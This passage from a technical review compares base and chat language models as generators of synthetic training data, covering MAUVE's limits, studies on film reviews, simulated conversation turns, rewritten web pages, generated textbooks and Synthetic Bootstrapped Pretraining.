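Nobody knows the probability of every possible text, so a program has to estimate P and Q from samples. A clustering algorithm pools the embedding vectors of the human and generated texts and sorts them into groups. The program then estimates P from the share of the human texts that falls into each group, and Q from the share of the generated texts that does.

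The scaling constant c strongly affects the result. Suppose a human collection is half exercises and half explanations, the generator writes only exercises, and the algorithm sorts exercises and explanations into separate groups. For the same texts, the area is 0.28 if c is 5, the value that Pillutla and colleagues recommend, and 0.91 if c is 0.9, a value from earlier work that Banayeeanzade and colleagues mention.

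MAUVE scores also depend on the number of texts and groups. In *SOL*, which proposes a rival measure, Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026) kept the generator and dataset fixed and used the usual rule of one group per ten texts. The score still hadn't settled at 5,000 texts. Rankings are steadier. They hardly changed when Pillutla and colleagues varied the number of groups from 100 to 5,000. *Clustering and Median Aggregation Improve Differentially Private Inference* (2025) also advises trusting the ranking rather than the absolute value. MAUVE can therefore rank generators within one study, but a generator that scores 0.7 in one paper may be worse than one that scores 0.5 in another.

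MAUVE agrees fairly well with human judgement, at least for older models. Its ranking of web text from versions of GPT-2 had a correlation of 0.95 with people's ratings of how human the text seemed. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) lowers this to 0.86 in the worst case, after allowing for variation between runs, and finds that the embedding is the most important component.

The embedding can also hide signs of an assistant persona. MAUVE commonly represents a text by a model's internal state at the last token. When Kornhardt and colleagues replaced tokens near the beginning of texts with random ones, this version of the score didn't detect the damage. It might also miss a "Certainly!" at the start of every chapter. *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (2022) found that the groups reflect syntax and coherence but not several kinds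 of surface change. A search for stock phrases is therefore still necessary when the MAUVE score is good.

### Reviews and abstracts from a base model and its chat version

Banayeeanzade and colleagues wanted to generate text that resembles a private collection without exposing any record in it. Their method averages the difference between a model's internal activations on real and generated texts, and adds enough noise to hide the influence of any single record. They then add the resulting vector to the activations during generation, a technique called steering, which makes the output more like the real collection.

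One study compared how Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version generate IMDb film reviews. For each type of review, positive or negative, both models received the same two fixed examples, which the base model had written and a program had picked for their resemblance to real reviews. To test how useful the generated reviews were, the researchers used them to train BERT, a small language model, to classify reviews as positive or negative, then had it classify real ones.

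| Source of the reviews | MAUVE (out of 100) | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, two fixed examples | 28.6 | 86.3% |
| Chat model, two fixed examples | 0.8 | 84.4% |
| Base model with steering | 67.8 | 84.7% |
| Chat model with steering | 7.8 | 86.8% |
| Real reviews | 89.3 | 90.7% |

Real reviews score below 100 on MAUVE because two samples of them also differ by chance. Without steering, the base model's MAUVE score was 36 times the chat model's, but the classifier trained on the base model's data was only 2 points more accurate. With steering, the base model's MAUVE score was still much higher, but the chat model's data produced a slightly more accurate classifier. Accuracy varies by up to 1.6 points between runs, so neither lead in accuracy is certain.

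The temperature of 1.6 probably hurt the chat model, since Zhu and colleagues found that Llama chat models generally stay coherent only up to about 1.0. One hotel review from the steered chat model becomes nearly nonsensical. But temperature can't explain the whole gap, because three other private methods ran chat models at 1.0 to 1.2 and none scored above 3.1 on the film reviews.

The base model's results depended heavily on the examples in its prompt. With no examples, it scored 19.2 and its classifier reached 83.2%. With two generated examples that no program had selected for their resemblance to real reviews, those figures fell to 11.4 and 73.9%. With two real reviews, newly drawn for each call, they rose to 61.3 and 87.4% without any steering. A developer with no privacy constraints can therefore get most of the closeness to human writing from ordinary few-shot prompting with changing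 human examples.

The team also tested three other collections. The next table gives results with steering, under a somewhat looser privacy setting.

| Material | MAUVE, base | MAUVE, chat | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 72.3 | 8.4 | 84.3% | 86.9% |
| Yelp reviews of businesses | 62.9 | 12.8 | 83.8% | 75.8% |
| Abstracts of biology papers | 62.2 | 35.8 | 86.0% | 86.4% |
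| Peer reviews of AI papers | 33.0 | 11.9 | 66.4% | 67.6% |

The base model's text was closer to human writing on all four datasets, but classifiers trained on its data were clearly better only for Yelp. The abstracts are the closest of the four to textbook prose. The chat model's MAUVE score was much closer to the base model's on abstracts than on the other datasets, and classifiers trained on each model's abstracts were equally accurate at sorting abstracts into four fields of biology. Formal scientific writing may leave less room than film reviews for the two models to differ.

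Base models also differ from one another. On Yelp, with two fixed examples and no steering, Olmo 3 scored 72.7, Llama 3.1 44.1, Qwen3 33.1 and Gemma 3 27.0. Olmo 3 did best even though its midtraining included instruction data, so some exposure to such data doesn't prevent a model from writing like people. The Qwen and Gemma models were only about half the size of the other two, which may partly explain their lower scores.

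### Why closeness and usefulness come apart

A classifier of film reviews only has to learn which features separate praise from complaint, and chat models make those features obvious. A classifier trained on real reviews gave the expected label to 96% of the steered chat-model reviews, 91% of other real reviews and 87% of the steered base-model reviews. Real reviewers often mix praise with complaints. In the Yelp samples, a base-model review criticizes the price of a steak but recommends the restaurant, while a chat-model review opens with a warning in capital letters to avoid a car repair shop and keeps a furious tone to the end.

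A collection of such one-sided reviews gets a lower MAUVE score because it covers only part of what people write, but the reviews may be clear examples for the classifier. Similarly, the chat model produced fewer new openings as it wrote more reviews. This makes the collection less like human writing, but a classifier doesn't need varied openings to recognise a bad review.

The original version of an earlier private method used a chat model. On Yelp, it scored 8.9 on MAUVE, with a classifier accuracy of 91.0%. A later version, which used a base model and a better way of grouping examples, raised MAUVE to 69.8 but accuracy only to 91.3%.

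Unlike a classifier, a language model trained on the reviews learns to reproduce the text itself, including its openings and tone. Closeness to human writing should therefore matter more for a student that will write prose than for one that will classify it. For a student that has to solve physics problems, correct solutions matter most, and MAUVE doesn't check them. The reliable test of usefulness is to train the intended kind of student and measure it on the intended task.

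### Seven model pairs in conversation

Kang and colleagues compared base and chat models as stand-ins for people in conversation. They name seven matched pairs from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 7 to 24 billion parameters, but their full tables give results for only six. The conversations came from five collections. One contains Reddit threads, two contain chats between people and AI systems (WildChat and LMSYS), and two contain conversations with a practical goal, which is finding restaurants and other services in MultiWOZ and planning a trip in DialOp. For each conversation, every model wrote eight versions of a person's next turn. The base models continued the transcript, while the chat models were told to continue as the user.

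The team first used perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, to measure how well each model predicted what the person had actually written. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A model that has learned the mixture of human authors should predict human text about as well as its own.

| Model, on Reddit | Perplexity of human text | Perplexity of its own text |
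|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 13.2 | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 23.2 | 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, base | 12.9 | 16.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, chat | 32.2 | 2.8 |

The chat models assign much higher probability to their own text than to human text. Kang and colleagues describe the base models as showing near-parity, which is generous, because base-model output is less predictable than human text. The gap is wider on WildChat, where the Mistral base model had a perplexity of 3.6 on human turns and 9.0 on its own. Some of the variety in base-model output may therefore be noise beyond normal human variety, which fits these models' tendency to drift.

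The next table gives the range of MAUVE and Vendi scores across the six pairs. MAUVE is on a scale from 0 to 1 here, and the Vendi score is the effective number of different replies out of eight.

| Collection | MAUVE, base | MAUVE, chat | Vendi, base | Vendi, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.96–0.97 | 0.41–0.90 | 6.2–6.5 | 3.3–5.1 |
| WildChat | 0.86–0.97 | 0.46–0.87 | 6.0–6.1 | 3.3–5.5 |
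| LMSYS | 0.82–0.95 | 0.59–0.83 | 6.2–6.4 | 3.2–5.3 |
| MultiWOZ | 0.62–0.71 | 0.35–0.75 | 4.9–5.1 | 2.3–3.9 |
| DialOp | 0.46–0.64 | 0.08–0.49 | 6.3–6.5 | 2.4–4.8 |

The base model was more diverse in all 30 comparisons. The true difference may be larger, because the team removed identical replies before scoring, which probably raises the diversity score of a model that repeats itself. On MAUVE, the base model scored higher in 28 of the 30 comparisons. Both exceptions are Qwen2.5 models on MultiWOZ, where the chat versions scored slightly higher. MultiWOZ prompts list what the person wants to book, so the next turn is often a plain request, and a chat model may do well just by following the list.

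### Selecting drafts instead of rewriting them

Base models sometimes drift off topic or produce text that no longer fits what the speaker wanted. To correct this, Kang and colleagues use a selection method they call a tandem, in which a chat model (here Qwen3-14B) picks one of several base-model drafts and returns it unchanged. In one version, the chat model first plans what the speaker would want to say and then scores the drafts. In another, it checks the drafts in order and picks the first that meets every criterion in a rubric.

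The results below are for drafts by the base version of Mistral-Small-24B, with its chat version for comparison. Each cell gives the MAUVE score followed by the Vendi score.

| Collection | Base model alone | Tandem | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.97, 6.2 | 0.93, 5.4 | 0.90, 5.1 |
| WildChat | 0.97, 6.0 | 0.97, 5.1 | 0.62, 5.5 |
| LMSYS | 0.95, 6.2 | 0.94, 5.3 | 0.70, 5.3 |
| MultiWOZ | 0.67, 5.1 | 0.87, 3.9 | 0.67, 3.9 |
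| DialOp | 0.59, 6.4 | 0.57, 5.8 | 0.49, 4.8 |

Selection mostly preserved the base model's closeness to human writing and improved relevance. On MultiWOZ, the selected replies matched the human mix of requests, answers and thanks more closely than the base model's own replies did. The large MAUVE gain on MultiWOZ is less dependable, since the score fell from 0.71 to 0.40 when Qwen3-14B-Base wrote the drafts.

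Kang and colleagues say that the tandem keeps nearly all of the base model's diversity, but the Vendi score fell by 10–22%. On WildChat, the tandem was even less diverse than Mistral's chat version. Choosing the best of many drafts magnifies any bias in the selector. Suppose 70% of sound friction drafts involve level ground and 30% a slope, and the selector scores level ground slightly higher. If it takes the highest-scoring of eight sound drafts, it chooses a slope problem only when all eight involve slopes, about once in 15,000 times. If it takes the first sound draft, slope problems keep their 30% share. The rubric version is therefore the better model for a varied exercise set, although the published scores don't distinguish between the two versions.

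The tandem works only if a base model writes the drafts. When Qwen3-14B selected among its own drafts, its MAUVE score on Reddit was 0.73 and its Vendi score was 3.1, slightly worse than without selection.

Selecting among a base model's drafts is clearly better at keeping out assistant wording than rewriting them, as BARE does, because a greeting can appear only if the base model wrote one. The film reviews offer some support for this. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues had a small chat model discard badly written drafts, MAUVE rose slightly, from 69.4 to 72.3. Neither team counted assistant phrases, and nobody has compared selecting and rewriting on the same drafts.

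One disadvantage of a selector is that it can't repair flawed drafts. If 30% of drafts are sound, a set of eight has a 94% chance of containing at least one sound draft. At the telecom base model's 3.4% yield, that chance is only 24%. Kang and colleagues' rubric prompt requires the chat model to choose a candidate even if all of them are bad. That may be tolerable for casual conversation, but for exercises the prompt should allow the model to reject the whole set.

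### Human likeness and textbooks

How closely a model's reviews and conversations match human writing is a poor guide to how well it will write textbooks. People write clumsy and confused replies, so a set of generated replies with the same flaws can score well. In one WildChat conversation, after the person had asked whether the assistant was ChatGPT 4, the Mistral base model continued with "How can we make you the me?", yet its replies as a whole scored 0.97. Typing errors and half-finished thoughts also make generated forum posts more like real ones, but they would be faults in a textbook.

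A developer could run MAUVE with real textbooks as the human collection. A good score would suggest that the generated chapters have the style and range of published ones. It wouldn't show that the physics is right, because a chapter with a wrong formula can have almost the same embedding as a correct one. Banayeeanzade and colleagues warn that the measure doesn't capture factual consistency.

Matching human writing also means reproducing human voices. One of the base model's Yelp reviews is convincing because of details like a couple finding the restaurant after changing hotels, and the owner's wife playing the guitar and a small accordion for the guests. For technical data with few people in it, a collection of reference manuals is a better comparison than general human writing, and a high score against Reddit or Yelp is a reason for caution.

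## Textbooks and rewritten documents at pretraining scale

Pretraining uses billions of tokens, far more than the exercises and reviews in the experiments described so far. The controlled studies at this scale vary the prompt, the source text or the generator's size, but they don't compare base and chat generators. One method works without a chat model by training a base model to write new web documents from old ones.

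### Three ways to generate a document

A developer can give the generator only a topic, perhaps with an audience or an outline, and ask it to write a document. Cosmopedia began this way, as did the textbooks for phi-1.5, the successor to phi-1. *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (DatologyAI, 2025) calls this approach generator-driven. In rewriting, the generator receives a whole document and returns its content in another form, such as an encyclopedia article or a list of questions and answers. In continuation, it receives part of a document and writes what might come next.

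Base models are best suited to continuing text, because that is all they do in pretraining. Rewriting is harder for them because few web pages contain a document followed by a new version of it. A few-shot prompt would therefore need several complete documents with their rewrites.

Projects often combine these designs. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* generated its textbooks from web pages. A 7-billion-parameter model read a page, outlined a ten-chapter book, and wrote each chapter from the outline alone. One outline in the paper is for a textbook on the Baltimore Orioles baseball team's spring training, with chapters on the team's practice fields and injured players. The web page supplied the subject, but any fact missing from the outline had to come from the model's memory.

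### What a source document contributes

*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives figures for phi-1.5 that work out to an average of a million tokens for each of its 20,000 topics, equivalent to a thousand chapters of a thousand tokens each. All the differences between chapters on the same topic had to come from changes to the prompt and the generator's randomness.

With source documents, part of the variety comes from the people who wrote them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, point to two sources of variety, the choice of document and the randomness of what the model writes from it. If D is the source document and X the output, the entropy of the output splits accordingly:

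H(X) = I(X; D) + H(X | D).

The mutual information I(X; D) measures how strongly the output depends on the source, and H(X | D) measures the variety among outputs from the same source. Exponentiating their sum gives a product of effective numbers. Suppose a developer has a million source documents, a chat model can write an effective two versions of each, a base model can write an effective six, and outputs from different sources never coincide. The chat model can then produce two million effective documents and the base model six million.

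A developer who generates one document from each of a million sources gets a million different documents from either a base model or a chat model. Source documents therefore remove much of the base model's advantage in variety of subject matter, but the chat model's documents may still share a layout, an opening and a tone.

Sources also supply facts, so a generator rewriting a page about a pump can take the pump's capacity from the page instead of relying on its training. But sources bring in errors, advertising and personal details too.

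### Textbooks against rewritten web pages

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* compares textbooks and rewritten pages produced by the same generator. The main datasets all came from a chat model, Mistral-Instruct-7b-v0.1, although the paper's general description mentions only "Mistral-7B".

The team trained more than a thousand student models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. Besides the textbooks, they used web pages rewritten in the style of Wikipedia and web pages rewritten as questions and answers. They trained students on unfiltered web text alone, on each kind of synthetic data alone, and on mixtures.

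Students trained only on rewritten pages did about as well as those trained on web text, while those trained only on textbooks did notably worse. Adding web text to either kind of synthetic data helped in every case. With one third rewritten text and two thirds web text, a student reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than with web text alone at larger data budgets. For a 1-billion-parameter student, a mixture with one third textbooks overtook plain web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two thirds textbooks did not. In a finer search, the best share of Wikipedia-style text was about 30% at every scale. The best share of textbooks was often below 5% for small students and small budgets, and rose with scale.

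The test put textbooks at a greater disadvantage than rewritten web pages. The team measured how well each student predicted human text, including patents, court opinions, film subtitles and novels, from Wikipedia and 14 parts of the Pile. A student that had read only textbooks would predict subtitles badly even if people had written the textbooks. The team likens the textbook results to model collapse, the decline in quality that can follow when models train on model output, but this mismatch between training and test text is a simpler explanation for at least part of the poor performance. The study didn't test reasoning or coding, the abilities that synthetic textbooks are supposed to teach.

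Models trained on text written from a topic score higher on question-answering benchmarks. DatologyAI trained 8-billion-parameter models on 180 billion tokens, 40% synthetic data and 60% ordinary web text, and averaged their accuracy over 14 tests.

| Synthetic part of the mixture | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (web text only) | 56.6% |
| Web pages rewritten as questions and answers | 58.4% |
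| Cosmopedia, written from topics | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-Synth, rewritten in several forms | 61.1% |
| BeyondWeb, DatologyAI's own rewriting method | 63.7% |

Cosmopedia did as well as the simple rewrites even though the version tested has only about 27 billion tokens, so the student models made nearly three passes over it. The more elaborate rewriting methods did better, but they started from web pages filtered for quality. DatologyAI sells data curation, which is a reason for some caution about BeyondWeb's lead.

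DatologyAI also tested whether textbooks help mainly by packing more information into each token. It asked an 8-billion-parameter model to summarise web pages and trained small students on the summaries. These students averaged 46.7%, compared with 47.1% for students trained on Cosmopedia and 45.5% for students that read the same web pages twice. At this scale, summaries therefore provided most of Cosmopedia's gain over repeated web pages.

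### Prompts and generator size

Niklaus and colleagues compared rewriting prompts under nearly identical conditions. An instruction-tuned Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters rewrote high-quality web pages from FineWeb. A student model with 1.2 billion parameters then trained on 21 billion tokens, half synthetic and half original web text. The scores combine results from 12 benchmarks.

| Synthetic half of the data | Score |
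|---|---|
| Mathematical word problems with solutions | 15.31 |
| Tables with a question and answer | 14.83 |
| Varied questions and answers | 14.58 |
| Lists of frequently asked questions | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 14.30 |
| Continuations of the page | 13.73 |
| Paraphrases in the style of Wikipedia | 13.14 |
| Summaries | 13.01 |
| Passages in the style of a textbook | 11.81 |

Without synthetic data, a student trained only on the good FineWeb pages scored 11.82, and one trained on DCLM, a different web collection, scored 13.77. Compared with using the FineWeb pages alone, adding textbook-style passages did not improve the score, while adding exercises raised it by 3.5 points.

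This ranking partly reflects the choice of benchmarks, which include school mathematics and questions about tables and passages. The best prompts produce text in those formats. Niklaus and colleagues distinguish better data from a closer match to the benchmarks' format. With a different generator, tables raised the score on SQuAD, a test of questions about passages, by 18.72 points over DCLM, but the same students were worse at choosing sensible endings for everyday situations. A developer can most safely conclude that training on exercises makes a student better at similar exercises.

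Removing the original web text lowered the score of the student trained on tutorials from 14.30 to 12.32. Most of the loss was in everyday language understanding, while its score on mathematical problems barely changed (from 15.31 to 15.20).

Larger generators hardly helped. The next table gives scores for students trained on word problems by Gemma 3 models of five sizes.

| Student | 270M generator | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
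|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion parameters | 13.80 | 15.31 | 15.06 | 14.68 | 14.76 |
| 6.2 billion parameters | 14.39 | 16.85 | 16.69 | 17.06 | 16.69 |

Runs with different random seeds varied by 0.16 to 0.49 points, so many of the differences above 1 billion parameters could be due to chance. However, a more complicated prompt, which asks the generator to plan before rewriting, worked better with a 4-billion-parameter model.

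Other studies found a higher threshold. DatologyAI saw little improvement from generators larger than 3 billion parameters. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, rewrites by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were better than those by a 3-billion one, but those by a 70-billion model were no better, and for Wikipedia-style text they were worse. All three studies tested rewriting. A generator that writes a textbook from a topic has to supply the facts itself, so its size probably matters more.

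### When consistent output makes worse data

Niklaus and colleagues also compared generators from six families, all with 1 to 2 billion parameters. SmolLM2, from Hugging Face, produced the best training data, with an average of 16.55 over four prompts. Qwen3 produced the worst, at 14.49, although it followed instructions better. In a sample of 1,000 word problems from each, every Qwen3 output had a separate problem and solution, while only 68% of SmolLM2's had a complete solution.

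Niklaus and colleagues attribute the gap to what they call template collapse. In that sample, 115 of Qwen3's outputs began with identical text, while SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times. SmolLM2's texts also varied more in length. In a larger sample of 10,000 outputs per model, 7,619 of Qwen3's began with "Problem:", while SmolLM2's had 1,897 different openings.

This is the most encouraging result at this scale for anyone who wants to use a base model, since SmolLM2's output has a base model's typical strengths and faults. It suggests that pretraining can tolerate many unfinished solutions if the text is varied. But the evidence for template collapse as the cause is fairly weak. The correlation between consistent formatting and student performance was only −0.29, and a program can easily delete the word "Problem:". SmolLM2's instruction tuning also included rewriting tasks,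 which may have made it better at this task. Both models are instruction-tuned, so the comparison doesn't directly test base models.

Small generators also make a low yield practical. Niklaus and colleagues used SmolLM2 to produce FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens, in about 14,700 GPU hours. If a base model of the same size and speed were used and only 30% of its output were usable, producing the same amount of usable text would take about 49,000 GPU hours. A 70-billion-parameter chat model took about 352,000 GPU hours to generate REWIRE, an earlier dataset of 400 billion tokens. The 49,000-hour estimate leaves out checking, which could easily take more compute than generation.

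### Continuing web pages

DatologyAI tested continuation in a setting where good web text is scarce. It took 20 billion tokens of web text, cut each paragraph near the middle and kept only the second halves, about 10 billion tokens. It trained one student model on these tokens twice, and another on them once plus 10 billion tokens of continuations. It trained the remaining students on either all 20 billion original tokens or a mixture that included BeyondWeb data.

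| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Half the web text, read twice | 45.5% |
| Half the web text plus continuations | 46.2% |
| All the web text | 46.2% |
| Web text plus BeyondWeb data | 50.4% |

Continuation, which the paper treats as a naive method, brought only limited improvement over repetition, but that improvement was at least as large as the one from 10 billion additional tokens of human-written web text. Text restructured into more useful forms did better than continuations. A difference of 0.7 points between single runs could be due to chance.

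DatologyAI notes a confound: the generator was trained on far more than 20 billion tokens and could add knowledge from its own pretraining. It is also unclear whether the generator was a base model. The paper calls it "Llama-3.1-8B", but specifies the Instruct version when describing another dataset. The prompt, "Continue the following text in the same style as the original", is a request that a chat model would follow. A base model doesn't need it and might treat it as part of the page. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a base model would do with plain document openings.

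Niklaus and colleagues also used a chat model for their continuation prompt. Continuation scored 13.73, ahead of summaries and Wikipedia-style paraphrases and almost 2 points above the original web pages alone. It seems to be a reasonable way to get more text of the kind one already has. But continuing a forum thread only produces more forum text, so a developer who wants textbooks has to start from textbook passages, which are much scarcer than web pages.

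### Organising passages into books

*Beyond Rephrasing*, by researchers at Tencent and two universities, examines the organisation of whole textbooks. For each of 15,387 academic disciplines, the team retrieved passages from a pretraining corpus and sorted them into about 40 groups by subject. DeepSeek-V3.2 planned tables of contents from these groups for four audiences and in four styles. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B then wrote each section with ten retrieved passages in its prompt. Both are chat models. They produced 686,000 books, about 45 per discipline, totalling 32 billion tokens.

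The team then trained a model with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time, on 200 billion tokens late in pretraining. Only the books, 8% of the data, differed between runs.

| Books in the mixture | Average over 28 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Complete synthetic books | 55.90 |
| The same sections as separate documents | 54.88 |
| Sections from different books joined together | 54.89 |
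| Retrieved documents rewritten one by one | 54.73 |
| Human-written books | 54.81 |

Keeping the sections of a book together raised the score by about one point even though the text was identical, and joining unrelated sections into equally long documents gave no benefit. Complete books also scored highest in a smaller comparison with Llama 3 8B. The team trained each model only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain. One benchmark, school mathematics, accounted for 0.23 of the 1.02-point gain.

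The retrieved passages seemed to add little to the quality of a single book. A Gemini model rated complete books 9.38 out of 10 on average. The rating was 9.21 without passages, and 9.07 when the planner made the table of contents from the discipline's name alone. Books requested in one go scored 6.12 and were about a quarter as long. But these ratings assess one book at a time, so they can't show whether 45 books on the same discipline would have become more alike without different passages to work from.

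A base model could probably benefit from the same organisation, because a plan would help it stay on topic over tens of thousands of tokens, which is the task it handles worst. A chat model or a person could plan the chapters, and the base model could continue from one heading at a time. The study didn't try this, and a chat model's plan would reflect that model's preferences about what belongs in a book.

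### Teaching a base model to write related documents

Yang and colleagues, at Apple and Stanford University, wanted to get more out of a fixed collection of web text without help from a stronger model. Ordinary pretraining treats documents as independent, but many are related, such as a research paper and the code that implements it. Their method, Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining, uses these relations to train a generator.

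1. A base model is first pretrained in the usual way on the available web documents. Using an embedding model, a search program then finds the 200 nearest neighbours of each document. The team keeps pairs with a similarity above 0.75 and removes any pair that shares a run of 13 tokens, so that the model can't succeed by copying.
2. The team continues training the base model on these pairs. It reads the first document, d₁, and learns to predict the second, d₂, by maximising the sum of log p(d₂ | d₁). Because one document can have many partners, the model learns a range of possible companions for it.
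3. The model then receives documents drawn at random from the same collection and writes a new one for each, at a temperature of 1.0. A filter discards texts that repeat themselves.
4. A new model trains from scratch on the real and synthetic documents together. It may read a real document many times but reads each synthetic one only once.

The model learns its task from the pairs, without written instructions at any stage. A few-shot prompt also conveys a task through examples, but here there are millions of examples, and training on them changes the model's parameters.

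Yang and colleagues explain the method with a formula close to the one for a mixture of authors:

P(d₂ | d₁) = ∫ P(d₂ | c) P(c | d₁) dc.

Here c is the concept that the two documents share. To write a good companion, the model has to work out what the first document is about and then write something else on that subject. The formula assumes that related documents share only the concept, which is a simplification, since two reviews of the same film may also share a style and quotations.

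### Gains over repeating the same text

The models in these experiments had too little real text for the length of their training, so the baseline was trained on the same documents 20 times. An upper-bound model, which the paper calls an oracle, was trained on far more real text. The next table gives average accuracy on six question-answering tests.

| | 3B model, 200B tokens | 3B model, 1T tokens | 6B model, 1T tokens |
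|---|---|---|---|
| Different real tokens available | 10 billion | 50 billion | 50 billion |
| Synthetic tokens | 75 billion | 125 billion | 250 billion |
| Baseline accuracy | 47.66% | 55.35% | 58.29% |
| Gain from synthetic documents | +2.32 | +0.84 | +1.32 |
| Gain from more real text | +5.54 | +1.73 | +2.26 |
| Share of the possible gain | 42% | 48% | 58% |

The method recovered about half of the gain that more human text would have given. Results vary a good deal between tests. For the 6-billion-parameter model, nearly half of the total gain came from one test, WebQS. Without it, the share recovered falls from 58% to 49%. In a few cases the synthetic documents helped more than real ones, which suggests that chance differences between runs are fairly large.

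More synthetic text was not always better. In the longest runs, the best share was 12.5% of all training tokens for the smaller model and 25% for the larger one. In the shortest runs, most question-answering scores peaked at 37.5%.

The comparison matches the number of tokens each final model is trained on, but it does not count the compute used to make the generator. The generator starts from a fully pretrained baseline model, so the method requires two pretraining runs plus the search and the generation. This is less of an obstacle for a developer who already has a base model.

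Yang and colleagues also measured faults in the synthetic documents. They ran an automatic fact check on 10,000 documents from each collection and used a judge model to check 1,000 for repetition and irrelevance.

| Share of documents | 3B, 200B tokens | 3B, 1T tokens | 6B, 1T tokens | Real web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a factual error | 15.1% | 8.7% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| Unrelated to the source document | 25.6% | 7.8% | 6.0% | – |
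| Badly repetitive | 4.3% | 3.9% | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Near-duplicates among a million | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

Near-duplicates were about as rare as on the web, which is impressive for a million texts from one small model. However, the test, like ROUGE-L, compares only wording. The error rate fell with scale but was still more than three times that of real text. It would probably be higher for textbooks, because nearly every sentence in a physics chapter makes a claim that could be wrong, while many web pages are opinions or conversations with little to check.

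To test whether related pairs matter, the team trained another generator on random pairs. Its documents had an average similarity of 0.32 to their sources, compared with 0.66 for the normal generator. This confirms that the normal generator learns to stay on the subject. But the team didn't report training a student on the random-pair generator's documents, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain depends on relatedness.

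### How persona-free the documents are

Of the methods tested at this scale, Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining comes closest to avoiding an assistant persona. Its generator has had no post-training. The embedding model is from the Qwen3 family, but it only selects pairs. The final model starts from random parameters, so it lacks the shared starting point that makes hidden transfer most likely.

The remaining source of assistant text is the web collection. If it contains chatbot pages, the generator will learn from them and may write similar ones, especially when given one as the source document. Such pages should be about as rare in the output as in the collection, although Yang and colleagues didn't count them.

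Human voices appear throughout the generated text, as one would expect from a base model. Given a forum page about coffeehouses in San Diego, the generator wrote a first-person essay about looking for coffee on a trip, which complains about a "huge decrease in Asian flavors". It also wrote a promotional article that credits a photograph to a named photographer and places almost half of the city's coffee shops on a single avenue. Both read like web pages and contain details that the model probably invented.

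Some outputs are less personal than their sources. In an earlier version of the paper, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) list ten source documents and summarize what the generator wrote from them. Personal stories about swollen eyes became an impersonal guide to treatment, and a profile of a belly-dancing teacher became a general introduction to the dance. But a Minecraft tutorial became a question on a forum.

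A developer could use this behaviour to produce textbooks. If the generator were trained only on pairs whose second document is a textbook section or a worked exercise, it would learn to write teaching material in response to any page about friction, without a prompt or a chat model. Yang and colleagues didn't try this, and there may be too few suitable human-written documents to train on.

### Other generators trained to write data

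A generator trained for one kind of writing doesn't need to be a general assistant, but it may still learn from one if its training starts from an assistant model or uses examples that an assistant wrote. Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining starts from a base model and uses web pages as training examples.

Another example is the generator in Instruction Pre-Training, which turns documents into instructions with answers. According to *FineInstructions* (2026), the generator learned from academic question-answering datasets. People wrote the questions in many such datasets, so it probably sounds less like a chatbot than a general chat model would. But its output still consists of instructions and answers, and a student model trained on it learns to respond to requests.

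SYNTH, a dataset of 80 billion tokens, also came from specially trained models. Niklaus and colleagues describe its generator only as "fine-tuned", so it is unclear whether a chat model wrote the generator's training examples. If one did, the generator could reproduce that model's style even if it started from a base model. A student model trained on SYNTH scored 10.03 on their benchmarks, close to the 10.33 for Cosmopedia and below the 13.77 for DCLM. The students trained on SYNTH and Cosmopedia seem to have had no original web text in their training data, which probably lowered their scores.

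### The missing comparison of base and chat generators

None of these studies generates data with both a chat model and its base model, then trains otherwise identical student models on each dataset. Banayeeanzade and colleagues remark that existing pipelines choose inconsistently between base and chat models, but their comparison used small sets of reviews and abstracts. Shi and colleagues' telecom comparison used models of different sizes and did not train a student model.

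BeyondWeb raised an 8-billion-parameter student's accuracy by 7.1 points, while Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining gained between 0.84 and 2.32 points. The smaller gain is not evidence that base models write worse training data, because the studies differ in other ways. BeyondWeb compared its data with lightly filtered web text and used generators trained on far more text than the student. Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining compared its data with repetitions of good web text and gave its generator no outside knowledge. The studies also used different students and benchmarks.

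The studies show that a base model can produce large amounts of useful pretraining text with few duplicates and without an assistant. They also suggest that a base model's errors matter less in pretraining than in a small set of exercises, since results were good despite SmolLM2's incomplete solutions. They can't show whether a base model's output would improve a student model more than a chat model's output from the same source documents.

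Base and instruction-tuned models are difficult to compare strictly as generators because they need different prompts, so any difference between the student models trained on their text could come from the prompts or the generators.
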